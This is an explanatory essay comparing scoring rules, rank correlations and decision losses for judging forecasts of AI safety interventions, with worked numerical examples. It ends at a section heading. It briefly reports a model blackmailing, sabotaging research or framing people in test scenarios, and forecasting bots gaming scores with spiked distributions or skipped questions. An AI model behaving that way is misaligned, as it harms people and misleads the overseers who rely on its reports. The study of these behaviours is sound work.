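# Which accuracy metric should judge forecasts about AI safety interventions

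## What is being forecast, and why can the choice of metric change the winner?

An AI safety intervention is a technique meant to make an AI system behave more safely, such as a new kind of training data, a filter that removes harmful examples, or a change to the rewards in training. Researchers can think of far more interventions than they can test, because testing one usually requires training a model with it and then measuring how the model behaves. Forecasting takes much less work. Before any training starts, people or AI models predict how well each technique will work, and the laboratory or funder tests only those predicted to work best.

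Deciding whose forecasts to trust requires a metric, a rule that turns forecasts and results into a score. Proper scoring rules and other error measures assess how close the forecasts were to the results, while rank measures assess only whether the forecasts put the results in the right order. A decision loss measures what the funder or laboratory gave up by acting on the forecasts. The best forecaster can differ across these three kinds of metric, even when everyone has answered the same questions about the same techniques.

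Funders already have to choose between AI safety projects before the ideas are tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, which has £27 million for research. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The institute screened applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. Choosing projects this way involves an implicit forecast of their results, but the criteria include no number that a later result could contradict.

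Laboratories face the problem at a faster pace. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The agents tested roughly 150 methods per failure, each with about half an hour of training on a single chip. This was feasible because the models being repaired were small. Even so, each agent was already forecasting when it ranked a few candidate methods before every run and trained a model only with its first choice.

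### Measuring an effect

In *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to stop Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 from behaving badly in three fictional test scenarios. In each one, the model has a goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmail, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. The failure rate is how often the model commits the act, averaged over the three scenarios. It started at 22%.

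They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines very similar bait, and the failure rate fell by 7 percentage points, to 15%. That drop is what "effect" means here. They then used transcripts in which the assistant also reasons about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%, an effect of 19 points. Scaling up that kind of data to about 85 million tokens (word fragments) brought the rate to about 1%. A quite different dataset, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, did as well with 3 million tokens.

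Kutasov and colleagues call the first technique's weak result surprising. So people who know the model well can badly misjudge which intervention will work. This is a reason to record and score forecasts.

The unit also needs to be specified. Chen and colleagues report the share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score that a method closes, so cutting a failure rate from 22% to 15% closes about a third of the gap. If every technique starts from the same failure rate, this unit and percentage points rank the techniques in the same order. The rankings may differ when the techniques target different failures. A cut from 40% to 20% is larger in percentage points than a cut from 5% to 1%, but it closes half the gap, while the smaller cut closes four fifths.

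### Four forms of forecast

The most informative simple forecast is an effect size, such as "this technique will cut the failure rate by 15 points". *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) collected such forecasts for machine learning outside safety. Five leading AI models read 269 ideas for changing a program and predicted the score each change would produce.

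A forecaster can instead give a probability of success, which requires a definition of success. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) asked for the probability that further training on a given dataset would make a given model worse in a given way. The model counts as worse only if the worsening is statistically significant and exceeds the drift that training on harmless data causes in the same model.

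A third form is a choice between two options. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which one wins on more benchmarks (standard tests). Their specially trained system was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, it was right on 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9%, close to chance. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, use the same format for 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, but their answer key is the preference of experienced researchers, so a model can score well by sharing the researchers' mistakes.

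The last form is a full ranking from most to least promising, like the shortlists that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents made before each run.

Effect sizes can be sorted into a ranking, and a ranking determines the choice for every pair in it. But neither a ranking nor a set of pairwise choices is enough to recover the effect sizes. As Bansal and colleagues point out, a choice between two ideas reveals a preference but not its magnitude, so a forecaster who puts A above B could expect a gap of 1 point or 40. Pairwise choices produce a ranking only if the forecaster covers enough of the pairs and avoids cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10 for five techniques to 11,175 for 150.

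Probabilities fit less neatly into this scheme. A forecast of "15 points" implies success if the bar is 10, but it gives no probability unless the forecaster adds how far off the number could be. A list sorted by probability of success is a ranking, but it may not put the techniques with the largest expected effects first. Suppose one technique has a 90% chance of cutting failures by 6 points, another has a 40% chance of cutting them by 30, and each otherwise does nothing. With the bar at 5 points, the first technique ranks higher, even though its expected effect is 5.4 points and the second's is 12.

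What forecasters are asked limits which metrics can be used later. For example, a funder who collects only pairwise choices between interventions cannot calculate how far off the forecasters were on effect sizes.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a good set of forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated when their numbers agree with the results, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time and forecast effects match measured effects on average. Forecasts discriminate well when the cases that turn out higher were given higher forecasts, regardless of the exact numbers.

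*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example of why calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A hundred cardinals elect a Pope from among themselves. One forecaster gives each of them a 1% chance. This is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred succeeds, but useless for telling the cardinals apart. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everybody else. This forecast is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners succeeded, not 10%. But it gave the eventual Pope a higher probability than 95 of the other 99 cardinals, and anyone who had to prepare for the result would prefer it.

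The opposite failure, good discrimination with inaccurate probabilities, appeared in the *Alignment Forecasting* experiments. Chen and colleagues gave the same four pieces of evidence to a general-purpose AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and to a simple statistical formula fitted to past cases. The two discriminated about equally well. The chance that a randomly chosen positive case got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one (the AUROC) was 0.785 for the AI model and 0.801 for the formula. But the AI model did much worse on the Brier score, the mean squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. It scored 0.206, and the formula scored 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were positive, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17, better than the AI model, without discriminating between cases at all.

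A funder has only the forecast, so a calibration test for effect sizes should show what results tend to follow a forecast of a given size. Bansal and colleagues test the reverse, how forecasts vary with results. Their best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning that forecasts and results shared about half of their variation. The fitted line had a slope of 0.61, so a measured change of 2 units went with a forecast of about 1.2, and they conclude that the model underestimates large changes. Dividing 0.49 by 0.61 gives the slope in the direction a funder needs, about 0.8, which means that measured changes were on average a fifth smaller than the model forecast. By this test, the forecasts were slightly too large. Both findings are true because the most extreme results are partly luck, which no forecaster could have predicted.

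### Five techniques and three forecasters

An invented example can be used to compare the metrics. Five techniques, A to E, cut a failure rate by 20, 12, 10, 4 and 0 percentage points. Three forecasters predicted these reductions before anyone ran the tests.

| Technique | Measured effect | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 13 | 18 |
| B | 12 | 24 | 14 | 2 |
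| C | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Forecaster 1 gets the order right but doubles every size. Forecaster 2 gets every size nearly right but swaps the top two. Forecaster 3 picks the right winner but puts the other four in reverse order.

| Metric | What it measures | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Average squared gap between forecast and measured effect; lower is better | 132 | 10.6 | 42 |
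| Kendall's rank correlation | Match between forecast order and measured order, from -1 to 1; higher is better | 1.0 | 0.8 | -0.2 |
| Loss from backing only the top forecast | Points given up by backing the forecaster's favourite and not the best technique; lower is better | 0 | 8 | 0 |

**Forecaster 2 easily has the best squared error but leads to the worst funding decision.** A funder who has money for only one technique and follows Forecaster 2 will back B and get 12 points, when A would have given 20. Either of the other forecasters would have led the funder to A. Only two of Forecaster 2's numbers are wrong, A by 7 points and B by 2, but those errors happen to put B above A, and the decision depends only on that comparison.

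Forecaster 1's score of 132 looks terrible, but it is misleading. A forecaster who predicted zero effect for all five techniques would also have scored 132, because doubling an effect and missing it entirely produce errors of the same size. Forecaster 1's numbers are far more useful, since halving them would make them perfect, while no rescaling can improve a row of zeros. The loss column is misleading in a different way, because Forecasters 1 and 3 have the same loss even though only Forecaster 1 knew anything about B, C, D and E.

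Rankings on real leaderboards also change with the metric, though less dramatically. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored AI models on 1,367 real events, mostly sports, that people were betting on in a prediction market. Of the five models it highlights, GPT-5 came first on the Brier score and Claude Sonnet 4 first on calibration. Grok-4 came second on the Brier score but fourth on the money its forecasts would have earned. These differences are weak evidence, because the top two models were only 0.001 apart on calibration and the margins of error on earnings overlap. The market's own prices show the effect more clearly, with a better Brier score than every highlighted model except GPT-5 but worse calibration than all five.

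*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price, too many for noise to explain the results. One forecaster, the statistician, knew the process behind the prices and always gave the true average. The optimist said 5 every day and the pessimist 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error. The pessimist had the lowest absolute error, the plain size of the miss, with 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, because the price was low on most days and only occasional spikes pulled up the average. The optimist won when the miss was divided by the forecast. On two of these three measures of closeness, someone who gave the same number every day beat the forecaster who knew how the prices came about.

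Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast must either announce the metric beforehand or say which quantity they want, such as the average or the median. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions (2017)* adds a reason to announce the metric before looking at any data: the ranking of forecasters depends on the metric as well as on the forecasts and results, so anyone who picks the metric afterwards can also pick the winner. A laboratory that saw the scores above before choosing a metric could justify hiring Forecaster 1 or Forecaster 2, and could even make a case for Forecaster 3. Announcing the metric also changes what forecasters work on. If they know only the top pick counts, they will spend their time comparing A with B rather than on whether D is worth 4 points or 7.

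## What do proper scoring rules reward?

A metric can change what forecasters report as well as what they work on. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, so higher is better. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a website that runs public forecasting tournaments, uses the example of predicting whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly says 17% will score 0.72 on average, but could raise that to 0.80 by saying 5%, despite knowing that 5% is too low. A funder who paid people by this score would get exaggerated forecasts without knowing by how much.

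Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by reporting what they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest.

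### Scores for probabilities

Let q be the forecast probability that a technique succeeds. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the technique succeeds and q² if it fails. The logarithmic score is −ln q if it succeeds and −ln(1 − q) if it fails, where ln is the natural logarithm. With these definitions, lower scores are better.

The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If a technique fails, a forecaster who gave it a 99.9% chance of working gets a logarithmic penalty 2.3 higher than one who gave it 99%, but a Brier penalty only 0.02 higher. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite if a forecaster gives 0% to something that happens.

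It takes only a few lines to prove that the Brier score is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of success is p and reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gives the best expected score. Someone who believes 80% but reports 90% should expect a score 0.01 worse than if they had reported 80%. For the logarithmic score, the expected value changes with q at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at p.

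Absolute error fails this test. Someone who believes 70% expects a miss of 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%.

### Scores for effect sizes

Absolute error rewards forecasting the median, the value that the result is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Raising a forecast by one point shrinks the miss by a point when the result lies above the forecast and increases it by a point when the result lies below. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error until half the probability lies on each side. For a yes-or-no event coded 1 or 0, the best forecast is then 1 or 0, whichever outcome is more likely. Squared error gives large misses extra weight, which moves the best forecast to the mean.

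This matters for interventions because many of them probably do nothing and a few might do a lot. The technique from the previous section has a 40% chance of cutting failures by 30 points and otherwise has no effect, so its mean effect is 12 points and its median is 0. Under absolute error, a forecast of 0 has an expected error of 12, and a forecast of 12 has an expected error of 14.4. Under squared error, the forecast of 12 does better, with an expected error of 216 compared with 360 for the forecast of 0. The safer technique, with a 90% chance of cutting failures by 6 points, has a median of 6 and a mean of 5.4. Forecasters scored on absolute error would therefore rank the safer technique first, and forecasters scored on squared error would rank it second. A funder who wants the largest total reduction in failures needs forecasts of the mean, which squared error rewards.

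The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results, ranks its users by mean absolute error, measured in standard deviations. Users need at least 10 numeric forecasts with reported results, from at least 5 studies, to be ranked. This minimum is a sensible way to reduce the role of luck, but the ranking still rewards users for reporting the median of the outcomes they expect.

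A single number also hides how sure the forecaster is. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) fixes this by scoring a whole probability distribution. For every possible cut-off x, the distribution implies a probability that the effect will be x or less. The CRPS takes the Brier score of each of these probabilities and adds them up over all cut-offs:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of an effect of at most x, y is the measured effect, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise.

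For the risky technique, an honest forecaster gives 60% to no effect and 40% to an effect of 30 points. At every cut-off between 0 and 30, F is 0.6. If the technique does nothing, the score is 0.4² × 30 = 4.8. If it works, the score is 0.6² × 30 = 10.8. The expected score is 7.2 points, much better than the best single number's expected score of 12. *ScoringBench* (2026) points out that the CRPS is the same as the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. A funder who collects single numbers and scores them with the CRPS is therefore unknowingly rewarding medians again.

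The logarithmic score also extends to distributions, by using the height of the forecast curve at the measured result. Metaculus uses this score, and its *FutureEval Spring Results*, on a tournament for AI forecasters held from January to April 2026, describes some bots that concentrated their probability on whole numbers when only whole numbers could occur. This "porcupine distribution", as Metaculus calls it, raises the score without any better knowledge of the subject, and Metaculus has to convert such questions to a different format when it finds them. The same tactic works on failure rates. If a laboratory measures a rate over 50 test runs, the result can only be a multiple of 2%, and a forecaster who puts spikes on those multiples will gain. The CRPS hardly rewards this, because narrow spikes barely change the probability of falling below each cut-off.

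### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score rewards calibration and discrimination together. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, credit Murphy with the standard way of separating them. It starts by grouping all the cases that received the same forecast, and then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its actual success rate. It measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate. It's high when the forecasts sort the cases into groups with very different success rates. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall success rate, so no forecaster can affect it.

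Suppose 20 of 100 techniques succeed. A forecaster gives 90% to 20 of the techniques and 30% to the other 80.

| Forecast | Techniques | Successes | Success rate | Squared gap from forecast | Squared gap from overall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 80 | 8 | 10% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Weighted average | | | | 0.05 (reliability) | 0.04 (resolution) |

Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.17. The next table compares these forecasts with a corrected version and with those of a forecaster who knows only the overall success rate.

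| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every technique | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% or 30% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The forecaster who says 20% every time has no resolution, but is perfectly calibrated and therefore scores better than the one who says either 90% or 30%. Yet the second forecaster's 90% group succeeded six times as often as the 30% group, and a funder with some past results can correct those numbers, as with Forecaster 1's doubled effects. In the *Alignment Forecasting* experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol also scored worse than a constant forecast because its reliability term was larger than its resolution.

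The split is harder to use on real forecasts, which seldom repeat the same number often enough to form groups. Analysts usually put nearby forecasts into one bin instead, but Gruber and Buettner warn that the choice of bins can greatly change the estimate. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an extreme example. A forecaster says the chance of rain is 50.01% on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Anyone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% will be wrong every day. Yet with both numbers in one bin, the forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated and have no resolution, while in separate bins, reliability and resolution are both about 0.25, which is the worst possible reliability and the best possible resolution here.

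Small samples also make calibration hard to measure. If a forecaster gives each of five techniques a 30% chance of success, the share that succeed can be 20% or 40% but never 30%, so even an ideal forecaster will appear miscalibrated. Gruber and Buettner find that the most common estimate of calibration error is too high, especially when there is less data. With only a few dozen resolved forecasts about safety techniques, the total Brier score is easier to trust than its components.

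### Why two proper rules can disagree

Suppose ten events all happen. A cautious forecaster gives each of them 68%. A bold forecaster gives 99% to nine of them and 1% to the tenth. The bold forecaster has the better average Brier score (0.098 against 0.102) but the worse average logarithmic score (0.470 against 0.386), where lower is better for both.

Both rules are strictly proper, but they can still rank forecasters differently, because propriety only guarantees that nobody beats the true probabilities in the long run. Waghmare and Ziegel note that when two forecasters are both wrong, proper rules can rank them differently even with infinite data. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to all others.

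Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of the losses from many simple decisions, which explains the disagreement. In each decision, a laboratory adopts a technique if its forecast probability of success is at least some threshold t. If adopting a technique that fails incurs a loss of t, and rejecting one that would have succeeded incurs a loss of 1 − t, then t is the right threshold. At a probability of exactly t, adopting has an expected loss of (1 − t)t and rejecting has an expected loss of t(1 − t), so the laboratory is indifferent.

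Now fix a forecast q and add up the losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each threshold the same weight of 2. If the technique succeeds, the laboratory loses only at thresholds above q, where it rejected the technique:

∫ from q to 1 of 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − q)².

If the technique fails, the laboratory loses only at thresholds up to q, where it adopted the technique:

∫ from 0 to q of 2t dt = q².

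These are the two halves of the Brier score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the result without the factor of 2, but omitting it doesn't affect any ranking.

The logarithmic score instead uses the weight 1/(t(1 − t)). If the technique succeeds, the sum is then the integral of 1/t from q to 1, which is −ln q. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 1% or 99%. It grows so fast towards 0% and 100% that its total is infinite, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes. The logarithmic score therefore has no upper limit.

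The same calculation shows which forecaster does better at each threshold. Since all ten events happened, the only possible mistake is to reject. Following the bold forecaster leads to one wrong rejection at any threshold between 1% and 99%. Following the cautious one leads to none if the threshold is below 68% and ten if it is above.

| Thresholds | Forecaster with the larger loss | Difference in Brier score | Difference in logarithmic score |
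|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| 1% to 68% | Bold | 0.088 | 0.422 |
| 68% to 99% | Cautious | 0.092 | 0.338 |
| Above 99% | Neither | 0 | 0 |

Thresholds below 10% account for more than half of the 0.422 but only about a fifth of the 0.088. So the cautious forecaster gets a better logarithmic score mainly because of decisions to adopt something with less than a 10% chance of working.

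Some laboratories do face such decisions. A data filter that costs almost nothing and does no harm could be worth adopting if it has a 5% chance of working, and the cautious forecaster is better for that decision. A training method that makes a model much more expensive might need a 70% chance. A laboratory using a 70% threshold would have rejected all ten successful techniques if it had followed the cautious forecaster, but only one if it had followed the bold forecaster.

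Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore means guessing which thresholds the users of the forecasts face. This guess is implicit in the familiar rules. Even accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no calls, is a proper scoring rule when 50% separates yes from no, and it puts all the weight on that threshold. Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of three machine learning conferences in 2024.

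A funder who knows which decision thresholds are likely can improve on the familiar rules. Flores and colleagues derive versions of the Brier and logarithmic scores that average over only a chosen range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy decision. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) keeps every threshold but gives the likely ones more weight. Both approaches assume that each decision is independent of the others. Later sections cover users whose decisions are unknown and budgets that allow only a fixed number of choices.

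### How tournaments use these scores

Forecasters in a tournament usually answer different questions, so their raw scores can't be compared directly. For example, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that in June 2023, Metaculus' combined forecast had an average logarithmic score of 0.701 on numeric questions about AI progress, against 2.17 on all its numeric questions (higher is better on Metaculus). Prieto couldn't tell whether the AI questions were harder or had attracted less effort.

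The simplest correction is to measure skill against a baseline. Metaculus's Baseline score rescales the logarithmic score so that always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Forecasts must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the worst score to −897. In November 2023, the average score on yes-or-no questions was +13.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because about 70% of Metaculus questions resolve to No, according to its spring 2026 results. A forecaster who said 30% every time would therefore average about +12. Most safety techniques may also fail, so a fairer baseline would be to always forecast their overall success rate. Skill against that baseline is, in Murphy's terms, resolution minus reliability, all divided by uncertainty. This skill is −6% for the forecaster who said 90% or 30%, and 25% after the correction to 60% or 10%.

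This kind of baseline is the same for easy and hard questions. Metaculus' Peer score adjusts for difficulty by comparing each forecast with all the others on the same question, so the participants' scores on a question add up to zero. But a forecaster's score then depends on who else takes part, so an average of +15 among bots is not the same achievement as +15 among experienced people.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) explains its method. Each round then had 250 questions from prediction platforms and 250 generated from data series. ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. For questions from prediction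 platforms, the estimate is the squared error of the market price. For questions generated from data series, a regression estimates one number for each question's difficulty and one for each forecaster's skill.

The institute tested this in simulations where it knew the true ranking. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports rank correlations with that ranking of 0.91 for the adjusted scores, 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

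However, subtracting the whole of the market's squared error from a forecaster's gives too much credit on hard questions. Using data up to 11 August 2026, Dominus found that when the market's squared error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two thirds of a unit. The extra credit made almost no difference in the comparison between AI and superforecasters, but it could matter if one forecaster got mostly hard questions.

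ForecastBench converts its adjusted Brier scores into a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the average score. Perfect foresight gets 100%, and always saying 50% gets 50%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first called the index strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, but withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026 after readers objected. For a single question, the square root turns squared error back into absolute error, which rewards extreme forecasts. With hundreds of questions, this incentive nearly disappears. Taking the root doesn't change the ranking, because ForecastBench does so only after averaging.

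The index also changes for reasons unrelated to skill. Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. The index includes the average difficulty of all market questions, which had risen by 37%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, published that month by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. This is a fair objection to both the claim of parity and the method behind it. Difficulty adjustment can compare forecasters who share no questions only through other forecasters who answered questions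 in common with both, and the institute says the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Funders of safety research can avoid the problem by asking all forecasters about the same techniques.

Some forecasters will still leave questions blank. Metaculus tournaments scored under the March 2024 rules give 0 for a blank and rank participants by the sum of their Peer scores. In the spring 2026 tournament, a bot named Preseen-Chestnut had a slightly higher average score than the runner-up but came fifth because its total was lower. Since the average Peer score is 0, anyone who expects to do worse than the others on a question gains by skipping it. ForecastBench was stricter as of August 2026, requiring forecasts on 95% of questions and filling the gaps with forecasts of 50%.

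Averaging only the answered questions would be much worse. In the running example of five techniques, Forecaster 3 could answer only for A, get a squared error of 4, and beat Forecaster 2's 10.6.

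## What do rank correlation and pairwise accuracy reward?

Squared error put Forecaster 1 last for doubling every effect. Rank measures put Forecaster 1 first, for getting the whole order right.

### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau takes the techniques two at a time and checks whether the forecast names the better one. With R pairs in the right order and W pairs in the wrong order,

τ = (R − W) / (number of pairs).

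Five techniques make ten pairs. Forecaster 2 wrongly put B above A but got the other nine pairs right, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 0.9. If there are no ties, every pair that isn't right is wrong, so tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. The 77% accuracy of Wen, Si and colleagues' system is equivalent to a tau of 0.54.

Spearman's rho uses ranks, with 1 for the largest effect. It squares the difference between each technique's forecast rank and its true rank, and adds up the squares:

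ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of techniques. Forecaster 2 has A and B one place out each, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2/120 = 0.9. Forecaster 3's squared differences add up to 20, which gives a rho of exactly 0. Rho can also be computed from pairs, because the sum of squares is twice the total distance, in places, between the two techniques in each misordered pair. Putting E above A therefore costs four times as much as putting B above A, while tau charges the same for both.

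The AUROC applies when the results are successes and failures. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, describes it in terms of pairs with one success and one failure. A pair scores 1 if the success had the higher forecast, ½ if the forecasts were tied and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the average over all such pairs. The result therefore depends on the definition of success. If success means a cut of at least 10 points, then A, B and C succeed. Forecaster 2 gets a perfect 1.0, because swapping two successes doesn't change the score, and Forecaster 3 gets 0.33. If the minimum is 15 points, only A succeeds, and Forecaster 2 drops to 0.75 while Forecaster 3 rises to 1.0.

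### Ties

If a fourth forecaster predicts 20 points for A and 5 for each of the others, four pairs are right and six are tied. Pairwise accuracy is 100% if ties are excluded, 70% if each counts as half right and 40% if each counts as wrong. Counting ties as half right preserves the link with tau, since tau is (4 − 0)/10 = 0.4 and (0.4 + 1)/2 = 70%.

*Preference rules for label ranking*, a 2019 paper on predicting rankings, mentions another version for ties, called tau-b. It divides R − W by the square root of the number of pairs untied in the forecast times the number untied in the results. The fourth forecaster scores 4/√(4 × 10) = 0.63. Tau-b can reward forecasters for withholding what they know. If the fourth forecaster had a 60% chance of being right about each of the six tied pairs, ordering them would lower the expected score to 0.52.

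Plain tau has the opposite bias, because a forecaster who is only 51% sure that one technique beats another gains, on average, by ordering them. The funder then can't tell confident orderings from near coin-flips. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) give a correctly ordered pair λ points, a wrongly ordered pair −1 and a tie 0. For a single pair, choosing an order is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 1/(1 + λ). They set λ to ¼, which requires 80% confidence, and sorted 97 US employers by how much they discriminated against Black applicants. The best ranking had only four grades. They expected it to misorder about 5% of pairs, but to have a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the true order.

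### What the order leaves out

Changing the forecasts without changing their order doesn't affect these measures. Forecaster 1 would get the same perfect tau with forecasts of 1,000, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, or with −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5, which would be a prediction that every technique makes the model worse. A funder who knows only that a forecaster has a high tau can't tell whether the top technique is worth its cost, or whether it works at all.

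Scoring only the order is sometimes useful. Byrne points out that rank measures can compare forecasts that aren't probabilities, such as ratings out of ten, although they don't measure calibration. They also give the same score on any scale that keeps the results in the same order, so it doesn't matter whether the results are expressed as failure rates or as their logarithms.

Tau also gives every pair the same weight. A forecaster who swapped only D and E would have the same tau (0.8) and rho (0.9) as Forecaster 2. But a funder backing one technique would lose 8 points by following Forecaster 2 and none by following the other forecaster.

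### Giving the top more weight

Search engines have a similar problem, since users care more about the first few results than the rest. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson therefore proposed average-precision correlation in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*. For each technique from second place down in the forecast order, it takes the share of techniques above it that belong above it, then averages these shares, doubles the average and subtracts one. Forecaster 2's shares are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which gives 0.5. A forecast that swaps D and E instead has shares of 1, 1, 1 and ¾, which gives 0.88. *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (2017) warns that two ways of handling ties can give very different scores.

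Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) uses the size of the measured effects as well as their order. *RankDCG* (2018) gives the basic formula:

DCG = Σ gainᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where gainᵢ is the value of the item in place i of the forecast order, here the measured effect of the technique. Dividing by the DCG of the perfect order gives nDCG. For Forecaster 2, the DCG is 31.3 and the perfect order's is 34.3, so the nDCG is 0.91.

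| Measure | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 | Only D and E swapped | Whole order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Average-precision correlation | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.88 | −1 |
| nDCG | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

nDCG scores are easy to misread because the worst possible score can be well above zero. With these five techniques it is 0.60, and *RankDCG* likewise warns that a score of 0.56 might mean the worst possible order. Forecasters 2 and 3 have almost the same nDCG because Forecaster 3 put A first and A has a high value.

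A common variant makes Forecaster 3 the clear winner if effects are entered in percentage points. *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) gives the gain as 2ᴿ − 1, where R is the item's relevance grade. When R is the effect in percentage points, each extra point roughly doubles the gain, so A's gain is about 256 times B's. Forecaster 2 then scores 0.63 and Forecaster 3 scores 0.999. If the effects are entered as fractions, such as 0.20 instead of 20 points, the gains are almost proportional to the effects, and Forecaster 2 is narrowly ahead again.

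The discount for position is another assumption. Dividing by the logarithm makes second place worth 63% as much as first, third place 50% and tenth place 29%. These weights could suit a reader who may stop at any point on a page of search results, but they don't suit a funder with money for exactly three projects, for whom the first three places matter equally and the others not at all.

Tau can be weighted by position too, but the result depends heavily on the weights. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) finds that logarithmic weights barely change tau, while quadratic ones produce a measure almost unrelated to it. It recommends weights roughly proportional to 1/rank, and adds the weights of the two items in each pair. Multiplying them would give the pair of first and last items very little weight, even though confusing the best technique with the worst is a serious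 error.

### The likelier winner and the larger expected effect

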